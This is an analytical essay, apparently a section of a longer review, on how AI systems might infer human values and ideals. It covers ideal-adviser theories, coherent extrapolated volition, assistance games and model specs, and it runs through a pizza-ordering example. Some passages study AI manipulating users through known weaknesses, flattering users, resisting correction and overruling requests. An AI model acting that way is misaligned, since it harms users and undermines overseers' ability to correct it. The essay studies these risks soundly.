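A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 describes someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, when it really holds bleach. If they were fully informed, they would not want to drink it. Several philosophers define a person's good as what a fully informed and rational version of them, called an ideal adviser, would want the actual person to want. They don't define it as what the adviser would want for themselves because, as in Thoma's example of reading, a fully informed person would no longer want to learn things that the actual person still needs to find out.

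Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) defends an account of this kind, in which the adviser has complete and vivid knowledge of the person and their circumstances and makes no mistakes about how to achieve an end. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) lists Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) among comparable accounts of reasons for action. Smith also expected fully rational people to agree about what to want, which Railton's account doesn't require.

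Harriet's adviser might share her wish to be kinder, and tell her to want her co-worker to do well. Vividly understanding the co-worker's suffering might also make the adviser stop wanting it. But Railton frees the adviser only from ignorance and faulty reasoning, so neither result is guaranteed. The adviser could understand the suffering perfectly and still look forward to it.

David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that desires determine what is good should consult improved desires instead of actual ones. People replace a watch's battery so that it will show the right time, but the right time doesn't depend on the watch. If desires determine what is good, there seems to be no independent right answer for improved desires to match. Sobel replies with the example of testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean the person's palate between flavours so that the person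 responds to what each one is really like, even if the testers have no view about which should win. This is a good reason for a machine to correct Harriet's beliefs, but a much weaker reason to change anything else about her, such as how much sympathy she feels.

In 1995, Connie Rosati made two objections to ideal advisers, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. One is that people may not care about what their advisers care about. Suppose someone freely points out their friends' faults without knowing how much this hurts. An adviser who fully understood the friends' feelings would need empathy, and might then want things the actual person doesn't care about. Rosati compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of them loves it.

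Her other objection is that no single adviser could appreciate very different lives. People can try both liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming someone else, but a life of sympathy and a life of insensitivity each require a certain character. An adviser who could fully appreciate both might have no stable character from which to prefer either. Norlin points out that these objections apply to an adviser who knows everything. They are much weaker if the adviser knows only what the person could come to know. Such an adviser is also easier for a machine to predict.

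Rosati also argues that ideal-adviser accounts identify people with their present motives, which may conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among their motives. This seems right for Harriet, whose wish to be kinder is as much a fact about her as her wish to see her co-worker fail. But Beaulieu's reply doesn't settle how much each wish should influence her adviser.

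crazy88's post sets out four objections that Sobel raised in 1994. First, people's outlooks change, so an adviser based on someone at 30 may disagree with one based on the same person at 60. The second and third objections apply if people can judge some lives only by living them, and if living one life spoils their judgement of others. The adviser would then have to live each life in turn without remembering the rest, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that remembering a life this way would be enough to judge it fairly, and suspects that the process could drive the adviser mad. Fourth, an adviser used to perfection might decide that the actual person would be better off dead.

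### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to a machine and to all of humanity. He proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where those wishes agreed. He called what someone would want under these conditions their volition.

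In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is to have box B, and the machine can work this out just by correcting his false belief. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve must be stopped from hurting people. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It predicts that this hope will grow stronger, and that with less hatred Fred would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

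The machine works out Fred's ideal by predicting how he would change if he became the person he wants to be. Ice cream tests don't support this step, because this involves changes to Fred's feelings as well as his information. But the prediction is based on who Fred hopes to become, not on a programmer's view of murder.

Yudkowsky describes three ways in which such a prediction can be doubtful:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.
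- Spread is how unpredictable the result is.
- Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't.

These doubts should weaken the case for making something happen more than the case for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks the machine shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's volitions are too chaotic to predict, the machine should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

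According to a comment beneath crazy88's post, a computer might begin by building a model that predicts a person's decisions. It would then separate the person's values from their beliefs, replace the beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the model again. The person with the glass of bleach would then choose water. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a computer can't use behaviour alone to separate someone's values from the beliefs and habits that produce their choices. Coherent extrapolated volition would therefore require solving that problem before the computer could start predicting how people would grow.

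The post suggests using a parliament to handle disagreement among a person's possible selves. The machine would simulate versions of the person that had developed from different starting times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No version would need to live every life, which avoids the trouble with amnesia, but none could compare its own life with all the others. The result would depend on which versions were included. If most paths drove the person mad, members chosen at random might form a mad majority. A parliament also does little to stop advisers from looking down on ordinary lives.

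crazy88 and their co-author reply that the machine only has to estimate what a person values, whereas a philosophical definition has to be right in every case. This is a fair defence if there is something to estimate. If a person's values are simply whatever the procedure produces, then no independent fact can show that one procedure is more accurate than another.

### Building values from conflicting preferences

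Armstrong doubts that people already have a complete set of values that a machine could discover. In *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, a machine asks a person what they really want. The person answers "money", and says they are sure. If the machine assumes that people know their true reward function, it will start maximising the person's money. If it assumes that the person answered from a simplified picture of ordinary life, it will ask what they would think of having lots of money but nothing to buy, and being despised by everyone.

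Armstrong's alternative is to construct a person's values, a plan he discusses in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The plan starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons that people make in their minds while holding everything else fixed, such as wishing they were rich instead of poor. A machine would find these by asking short hypothetical questions that don't push people into unusual states of mind. It would estimate how strongly the person holds each preference, extend the preferences to new situations and combine them into a single utility function. The theorem about behaviour doesn't rule this out, because the evidence includes what goes on in people's minds. But Armstrong acknowledges that treating these mental comparisons as preferences is itself a normative assumption.

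People also have preferences about their preferences, and Armstrong uses these to adjust the weights of the others. Suppose a smoker's craving for a cigarette after dinner has a weight of 5, their preference for good health has a weight of 3, and their wish that cravings influenced them less has a weight of 4. If the machine subtracts the wish's weight from the craving's, the craving falls to 1 and health outweighs it. If the wish had a weight of only 1, the craving would fall to 4 and still outweigh health. So an ideal doesn't override other preferences just because it is higher-minded. Someone's vague wish to conform, for example, need not override their love for a particular person.

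In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong describes a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins and also has some stray preferences about objects on a conveyor belt. Its stronger preference that only the bins should matter removes the stray ones. It would also like to treat eggs and cubes alike, but this preference is too weak to make the weights it gives them fully equal.

The example also shows that combining preferences can require arbitrary choices. The robot had no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one anywhere else, so Armstrong had to choose a way to put the two on the same scale. He made their average values equal, and as a result some positions on the belt counted as good when common sense would count them all as bad. The robot's preference about bins happened to remove these values later, but a person might have no preference that would correct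 such an error. Armstrong hopes that any reasonable way of combining preferences will avoid disaster, partly because the preferences include strong ones against disasters. That might prevent the worst outcomes, but smaller choices would still be arbitrary.

### Asking what people pay attention to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that coherent extrapolated volition treats people as black boxes, which makes it hard to check the values a machine has learned. They prefer to ask people, but find that direct questions about values tend to produce slogans, rules and goals, so they ask what someone pays attention to when making a choice that matters to them. A person choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and intimate enough for a real conversation. Only intimacy reflects something the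 person cares about beyond the choice itself. They define a value as a set of such criteria that people often use together.

Five hundred Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation, took part in a trial of this method. Each picked one of three messages that a chatbot might receive: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and one asking about the weapons used by the January 6 rioters. An interviewer built on the language model GPT-4 then asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If participants answered with a slogan, the interviewer could ask what good the slogan was meant to protect, when they had lived by that value, or what someone they admired would notice. The process usually took about 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a value in the required form.

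The question about admired people could help reveal unmet ideals, because an impatient person can often describe what a patient parent would notice. But Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that values, as they define them, are hard to fake, because people learn what to pay attention to by living by them. If so, people will be worst at describing the ideals they have least often lived up to.

Participants next read stories, written by GPT-4, about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. A new value counts as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value either clarifies what mattered in the old one or balances that with something else. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting map, which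 they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

They ranked the values with PageRank, a method that also counts indirect support. If one person thinks A is wiser than B and another thinks D is wiser than A, the first person's vote also helps D. "Informed autonomy", the most common value among participants who had considered or had an abortion, rose in this ranking as more people took part but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This suggests that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, though this is only one case.

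Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position on the graph. Participants picked values that came from the other two messages about as often as values from their own (38.3% versus 38.2% of the times they saw them). This is some evidence that the values apply beyond the case in which people first described them.

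The judgements of wisdom are less reliable. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so people may partly have been agreeing with a persuasive story, a risk the researchers acknowledge. A stronger test would also include equally persuasive stories in which someone changed in the opposite direction. If people approved of both changes, the arrows would be weak evidence of their ideals.

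### When moral judgements change

A person's answers also depend on when they are asked. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including dependent children, expected years of life gained, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers analysed the answers of the 404 participants, out of 1,410, who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

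When a choice was repeated, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They changed their answers more often when each patient had several points in their favour, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude from these patterns that the changes were not just random.

The link between difficulty and changed answers is weak evidence for this, because noisy rationality predicts it too. People with fixed values who err only at random would still change their answers more often when they value the two options almost equally.

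The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 new pairs of patients. The predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation between agreement and time apart was only −0.12. Constant random error wouldn't produce such a trend, so this is better evidence that some people changed how they judged.

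Dividing people at the median on both measures gave 147 who were relatively stable in both their answers and their models, and 153 who were unstable in both. Models trained on one person's answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group than for the stable group. With a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model was less accurate for all groups. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict answers that vary at random. But in three out of four tests, errors in the unstable group also increased with the number of questions since training, so a model of these people can go out of date within days.

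The study could not establish which changes in people's answers a machine should follow. The more stable participants relied increasingly on the features they thought most important. They may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide to their ideals, or they may have been tired and ignoring the rest of the information, which would make the earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show which explanation is right, even when collected over time, and that machines also need to learn people's reasons.

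### Many possible endpoints

If two weeks of choices about kidneys can change how people judge, years of simulated reflection could change their judgments far more, and in different directions depending on how they reflect. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines, for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand, and insists that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't yet see, or its values may have become alien to his.

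Carlsmith's more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that the novel would make them an egoist too. An ideal self that has read everything would be an egoist and glad to have read the novel, while one that avoids influences the altruist now distrusts would still be an altruist. Nobody can settle which self is right by checking its values against the person's true values, because the procedure for constructing the ideal self was supposed to determine those values. Letting the ideal self choose the procedure doesn't help, since someone would first have to decide how to construct that self.

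Yudkowsky's main safeguard is to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and a machine could apply the same rule to the different ways one person might reflect. Suppose someone eats meat but feels uneasy about it. They would become a vegetarian after visiting slaughterhouses, but would eat only meat from well-kept animals after a year with a farming family. Both versions of this person would reject factory farming, so a machine that did their shopping could avoid factory-farmed meat and leave the rest of the diet to them. But the agreement would disappear if the machine also included a version who had read the egoist's novel and no longer cared about animals, so someone still has to decide which kinds of reflection count. Yudkowsky also came to doubt his rules about agreement before he finished the essay, because they could make it too hard to correct the programmers' original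 choices.

Yudkowsky put more trust in keeping the process open to revision. The programmers' version would be only a first attempt, and its main task would be to work out what procedure people would prefer instead. He also considered having a Last Judge look at the predicted outcome and decide whether to go ahead. Revision would let people correct mistakes they later recognised, but it wouldn't help if the process had changed what they regarded as a mistake, as the novel does to its readers. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points may lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard, and he is content with any that make the world a good place to live. That may be reasonable, but it means judging the results by values people already hold.

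Klingefjord and colleagues suggest revising values more gradually, with an AI proposing new values and people checking each step. This is safer than accepting a distant set of values that nobody understands. But each step may look like an improvement to people who have accepted the previous one, even if they would have rejected the final values at the start. A machine could reduce this risk by also showing people where a series of steps was likely to lead.

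Carlsmith would leave the decision to the person. He thinks that a hypothetical self's values have authority over people only if they choose to grant it. A machine could still tell Harriet what her co-worker is going through, point out that her plans conflict with her wish to be kinder, and describe how she might later feel about those plans. It would act on a new ideal only once she had adopted it. This approach doesn't require a uniquely correct endpoint of reflection, and it suits ideals that people already hold but fail to live by. However, the machine would still influence her through what it showed her and when. Many people would also never reflect on their ideals, and the machine would still have to decide how to treat them.

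## Helping, overruling and exploiting people whose weaknesses are known

A machine often has to respond before anyone has time to reflect. Suppose Maya told her AI assistant a month ago that she wanted to give up takeaway pizza, and at eleven one evening she asks it to order one. The assistant can't tell from the request whether she is giving in to a craving, has changed her mind or is making an exception after a hard week. It could respond in four ways:

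- Comply, by ordering the pizza without comment.
- Remind her of what she said, and order the pizza if she still wants it.
- Apply a restriction she agreed to in advance, such as blocking orders after ten.
- Override her, by refusing although she never agreed to any restriction.

Complying is right if Maya has changed her mind, but otherwise it only makes it easier for her to get pizza. A reminder helps if she ordered out of habit, but it helps less if she knows what she is doing, and by the tenth evening it is nagging. A restriction can work where a reminder doesn't, because she chose it with her weakness in mind, much as the sophisticated planner takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. It can also frustrate her when she has a good reason to order. If the assistant overrides her, it relies entirely on its own opinion of what she wants. She can still phone the restaurant, and she may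 stop telling the assistant about her resolutions.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a formal model of this kind of problem, now usually called an assistance game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward:

R(s, a^H, a^R; θ)

Here, s is the situation, a^H and a^R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is what the human values. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it, so neither learning nor teaching has to be made a separate goal.

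In the ideal solution, the human chooses actions partly to teach the robot. Maya isn't doing that at eleven at night, so the assistant needs a model of how she makes mistakes. Its best response can depend on which model it has.

Suppose the assistant starts out 80% sure that she still wants to give up pizza. If she does, a pizza is worth −2 to her, and if she doesn't, it is worth 2. People who don't want to give it up ask for one on 40% of evenings. A model with only random errors might predict that people who do want to give it up ask on 5% of evenings, while a model that includes temptation might predict 30%. After the request, the first model puts the probability that she still wants to give up pizza at

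(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 33%

and the second puts it at 75%. Suppose also that a reminder costs her 0.2 in annoyance, and leads half of those who want to give up pizza to cancel. The expected values are then as follows.

| Model of Maya's errors | Still wants to give it up | Comply | Remind | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors only | 33% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Temptation | 75% | −1.00 | −0.45 | 0 |

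An assistant with the first model would remind Maya, and one with the second would overrule her. But the table assumes she doesn't mind being overruled. If she minds by more than 0.45, a reminder is the best response under both models. How much she minds is part of θ, so the assistant has to learn that too.

If Maya had asked the assistant in advance to block such orders, it would have better evidence of her goal. Suppose this evidence made it 95% sure that she wanted to give up pizza. After she tried to order one, it would still be 70% sure under the first model and 93% sure under the second, and blocking the order would have the highest expected value under both. An advance agreement can therefore make the decision depend less on having the right model of her errors.

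### Helping someone who is still learning what they like

In an assistance game, the human already knows θ, but Maya may not know what she would enjoy eating instead of pizza. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help someone who is still finding out. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, someone repeatedly chooses between options without knowing how good each is on average. In the assistive version, the person asks for an option, and the robot either provides it or substitutes another. The person then experiences the result, but the robot never sees how much they enjoyed it.

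If people already know what they like and err only at random, the robot can provide whatever they have asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its expected total loss then stays finite, however long this goes on. The same rule can fail when people are still learning what they like. Suppose Maya's first curry is a poor one, so she goes back to asking for a familiar soup. If the assistant then starts ordering the soup every time, she will never find out that she usually likes curry better.

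The robot can avoid this by occasionally providing each option regardless of what the person asks for, and doing so less often over time. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot and the person will then eventually settle on the best option, if the person most often asks for whatever has been best on average so far. The robot has to overrule some requests to do this, even though it knows less about the person's tastes than they do.

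People who learn better on their own aren't always easier to help. Someone acting alone who repeats a choice after a good result and switches at random after a bad one never settles on the best option. But a robot that understands this habit can infer from each request exactly whether the last result was good, so it can do as well as if it had experienced the results itself. Chan and colleagues also prove that for a robot to choose the best of N options with an error probability of at most f, the person's requests must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which is best. With 16 dishes and a 10% chance of error, that is 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits.

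Chan and colleagues then trained neural networks to help simulated people who chose between four options 50 times. Each choice earned a reward of either 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward. In the last column, the robot relied on the false assumption that people already knew which option was best and erred only at random.

| How the simulated person chooses | Correct model of learning | Random errors only |
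|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after success, switches after failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the wrong model, the robot left four of the five learners worse off than if it had done nothing. With the correct model, it harmed only the near-optimal learner, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. The model of learning didn't always have to be exact. A robot trained to help people who usually take the option that has worked best so far also helped the next three kinds of learner in the table, but a robot trained on near-optimal learners harmed almost every learner.

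All the people in the study were simulated, and none of them minded when the robot ignored a request. They also didn't have Maya's problem, because they were trying to find the option they valued most and never gave in to temptation. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, a 2021 follow-up, adds a bias against risk. It also lets the robot see which kind of reward each choice produced, so the robot can observe how much an option's results vary and only has to learn how the person values each kind.

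### Better off, as judged by themselves

The usual objection to overriding people for their own good is that it is paternalistic. Part of the objection is that the machine may be wrong about what is good for them, which a better model would help with. Another part is that adults are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. This part applies even when the machine is right, so a better model doesn't answer it.

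In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein propose helping people by influencing their choices, for example by changing which option is the default, while leaving them free to choose differently. The aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". An assistant that hid pizza restaurants because its designers disapproved of pizza would fail this test, even if its users ate more healthily as a result.

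The test is easy to apply when a person's judgements agree. If Maya is allergic to an ingredient and hasn't noticed it on the menu, she would approve of a warning whether asked before, during or after ordering. The test is harder to apply to temptation, because her judgements conflict. Last month she wanted to avoid pizza, tonight she wants one, and tomorrow morning she may regret eating it. In ten years she may wish she had worried less about what she ate.

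Using her latest judgement would let the assistant influence its own assessment. Either order could pass the test afterwards, since she may come to like lentils if it orders the lentil soup, or enjoy her evening and decide that her resolution was silly if it orders the pizza. Using her calmest judgement avoids this, but requires assuming that people judge better away from temptation, which Bernheim and Rangel decline to do.

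The test can still rule out an action that Maya would object to before, during and after it, because she isn't better off by her own judgement at any of those times. She can also decide in advance which of her judgements the assistant should follow. That decision is also just an earlier judgement and shouldn't bind her forever, so the assistant could let her cancel it after a delay.

The donut buyer from earlier, who sets out for the cafe but switches to the donut when it is one step away, would need a delay of two steps. If the rule required only one step's notice, they would cancel it to get the donut. With two steps' notice, they would leave it in place, while someone who had really come to prefer donuts would cancel it. Choosing the delay requires estimating the person's impatience, so even this respectful form of help relies on a model of their weakness.

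Overriding someone without such an agreement is easiest to defend when the harm would be severe and permanent. Ordering a pizza is far less serious than, for example, asking an assistant while drunk to send one's savings to a stranger. Even in the savings case, the assistant could usually protect the person just as well by waiting until morning, which would leave the decision to them.

### Why knowledge of weaknesses may be dangerous

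A system that knows when Maya is likely to give in could use that knowledge to sell her more pizza. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than to know their values. They use Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, which has a reward function R, a planner p and a policy π. They define irrationality as any difference between a person's planner and a perfectly rational one. They call an AI aligned if it aims to maximise R for everyone, and powerful if it knows how to affect the world greatly.

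Knowing someone's policy gives an AI power, because it can predict how they will react to whatever it does. An AI that pursues its own goal and knows only what people value has to offer them something they value in return for their cooperation, while one that knows only their irrationalities can exploit those and give nothing back. Gorman and Armstrong also worry about well-intentioned projects, because programmers will probably have to add normative assumptions gradually, checking how the AI behaves each time. An AI that already knows how to influence people could resist further corrections before its values are right.

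They illustrate the argument with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 new videos each day and is rewarded only if the user watches it to the end. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe the content of each video, such as its genre and storyline. Another five describe its tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five numbers for what they enjoy and five for the tricks they are susceptible to. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user on content, and Δ_p is the distance on tricks, then

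P(watches to the end) = e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

value to the user = 10 − 100 Δ_R²

A video's value is measured against whatever else the user could be doing, so a video is worth watching only if Δ_R² is below 0.1. Tricks make people more likely to finish a video but don't add to its value.

Suppose a documentary has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.6. The user would finish it with probability e^(−0.65), or 52%, and it is worth 5 to them. A celebrity countdown has Δ_R² = 0.15 and Δ_p² = 0.1. The user would finish it with probability e^(−0.25), or 78%, but it is worth −5 to them. A recommender that maximizes completed videos will choose the countdown.

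Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew both the users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them with a reward of about −2.4. One that started with no knowledge of either got them to finish fewer than 40% at first and improved as it learned. Recommenders that started with only the preferences or only the irrationalities were equally good at getting videos watched, but the one that knew the preferences did users less harm. An aligned recommender, which always chose the video the user would most enjoy, got users to finish only about 46% of its videos but gave them a reward of about 3.

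Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn human values directly, instead of learning people's biases and using them to work out values from behaviour.

The simulation supports the warning better than the recommendation. The aligned recommender had full information about the users, including their irrationalities, and it was the only one that benefited them. The recommender that left users with a reward of −2.4 had the same information but a different objective. The recommender that started with only the users' preferences chose less suitable videos as it learned which tricks worked, and its users' reward fell towards −2.4. The simulation also doesn't compare ways of learning values, because Gorman and Armstrong gave some recommenders the users' preferences.

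### Whether a machine could learn values without learning weaknesses

Learning values directly may not be possible without some model of error. Gorman and Armstrong accept that behaviour can't reveal values without normative assumptions, and many of those assumptions describe how people's minds work. One of their examples is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Asking people what they value doesn't avoid the problem, since their answers need interpreting too.

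Still, a machine may need less knowledge to interpret people than to exploit them. In the donut example, a rough guess at the person's impatience was enough for a learner to rank the cafe above the donut. An advertiser would also want to know which evenings the person is tired and which photograph of a donut works best on them. Developers could perhaps give a system general knowledge of temptation without letting it build a detailed profile of each user's weaknesses. This would keep the useful part of Gorman and Armstrong's advice but limit the help the system could give, because Maya's restriction works only if it covers the hours when she is tempted.

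Withholding a model of human error may also achieve little if a system can learn one. Gorman and Armstrong say that an AI that learns human values will inevitably also learn about irrationalities, and every recommender they simulated without an aligned goal moved towards the behaviour of the one with full knowledge. In one version, the recommender received one randomly chosen fact about the user each time the user abandoned a video. It began no better than the ignorant recommender and soon almost matched the fully informed one. Real systems can do this too. Training on users' ratings made ChatGPT more flattering, although nobody had to give it a theory of vanity.

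If exploitative systems will learn people's weaknesses anyway, leaving those weaknesses out of value learning mostly makes systems designed to help less effective. The best reply for Gorman and Armstrong is that delaying the exploitative systems is still useful. A system that takes a year to learn how to manipulate people gives its developers a year to notice that its goal is wrong. This is a good reason not to give a detailed model of people's weaknesses to a system rewarded for sales or viewing time. It is a weaker reason to withhold one from a system rewarded for what users endorse later, though such a system might then learn to influence what they endorse.

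### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies now publish instructions for cases like Maya's. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, list five things the models should attend to when someone asks for help:

- Immediate desires are what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally.
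- Final goals are the reasons behind the request. Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work.
- Background desiderata are standards that the person may never mention, such as keeping to the same programming language.
- Autonomy is the person's right to make decisions about their own life.
- Wellbeing includes the person's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests.

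Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to avoid encouraging people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't "endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their programming may not endorse relying on Claude to write it for them. This rule requires Claude to consider people's ideals as well as their requests. It would apply to the people in Cheng and colleagues' study who wanted to ask AI for fewer verdicts, provided they had told the assistant.

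Maya's request puts two of the constitution's concerns in conflict. Askell and Carlsmith describe enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, but paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. They want Claude to voice its concerns when a programmer asks for a bug fix it disagrees with, and then to make the fix as asked. By analogy, Claude would mention Maya's resolution once and then order the pizza. It couldn't pretend that the restaurant was closed, because the constitution rules out even white lies. Honesty therefore limits how Claude can use its knowledge of someone's weaknesses, even for their benefit.

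OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its instructions for its models, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to understand "human intentions and values" as well as specific instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage closest to Maya's case. Under it, models should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, as well as what the user seems to want now. For instance, a model can point out that a user about to send an angry email might regret it. But the model should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made.

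Under this rule, an assistant may use a model of human error to decide what to tell Maya, but not to decide for her. This is close to Carlsmith's view that an idealised self has authority over people only if they grant it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds a reason for the rule that concerns the company more than the user. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

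A restriction agreed in advance fits less easily into these rules. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to follow the later of two conflicting instructions from the same person. Taken literally, this would let Maya cancel her restriction just by asking for a pizza. Instructions from developers outrank those from users, so the maker of a meal-planning app could enforce a restriction that Maya had chosen in its settings. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version explains how past conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people intend. What Maya said last month could therefore justify a reminder even if it no longer counts as an instruction.

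Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, because a single reminder may be enough and waiting an hour usually does no harm. Maya's case is harder if she asks for pizza every Friday, hears the same reminder and orders it anyway.

Models also don't always follow their instructions. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave, using other models to judge the answers. It found inconsistencies of up to 20%. In one example, a model that was supposed to be realistically optimistic gave someone guarantees it couldn't keep.

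## From one person's values to the collective interest

Even if every assistant followed such rules perfectly for its own user, the users could still leave one another worse off without any of them making a mistake.

### When nobody makes a mistake

Suppose Ana and Ben fish the same lake and care only about what they earn. Each can fish lightly or heavily. The table shows their yearly earnings in thousands of dollars, with Ana's first.

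| | Ben fishes lightly | Ben fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Ana fishes lightly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ana fishes heavily | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben fishes lightly, Ana earns 4 by fishing heavily and 3 by fishing lightly. If he fishes heavily, she earns 1 by fishing heavily and 0 by fishing lightly. She does better by fishing heavily whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So both fish heavily and earn 1 each, although neither has a false belief, a weak will or a bad plan, and both would have earned 3 if they had fished lightly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

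A machine with an exact model of Ana's values would still advise her to fish heavily if its job was to serve her alone. Correcting people's mistakes can even make things worse. Suppose Ana and Ben both mean to fish heavily but keep oversleeping, so they fish lightly and earn 3 each. Each falls short of their own goal, since getting up on time would earn them 4 if the other stayed in bed. If each has an assistant that correctly diagnoses the problem and wakes them up, both fish heavily and earn 1.

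Changing the incentives would help. With a fine of 2 for heavy fishing, Ana would earn 2 instead of 4 by fishing heavily when Ben fishes lightly, and −1 instead of 1 when he fishes heavily. Fishing lightly would be better for her in both cases. The same goes for Ben, so neither would pay the fine, and their values and reasoning wouldn't have to change.

Something similar happens with jobs and public services. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite a survey in which roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. In the European Union, 68% of people agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Kazeev and Phan regard using connections as a rational adaptation to bad institutions. An applicant who refuses to use connections may lose the job to someone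 who does.

But people don't always reason as the table assumes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) points out that many people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Ana might fish lightly for this reason. A learner that assumed she was only maximising her own reward would misread her, perhaps concluding that she didn't care much about money. So a model of human choice has to include how people cooperate as well as how they go wrong.

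Groups of AI agents may have the same trouble. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an experiment with models trained to follow Claude's constitution. Teams of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that the experiment doesn't establish that the models were perfectly aligned to begin with.

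### Adding up preferences

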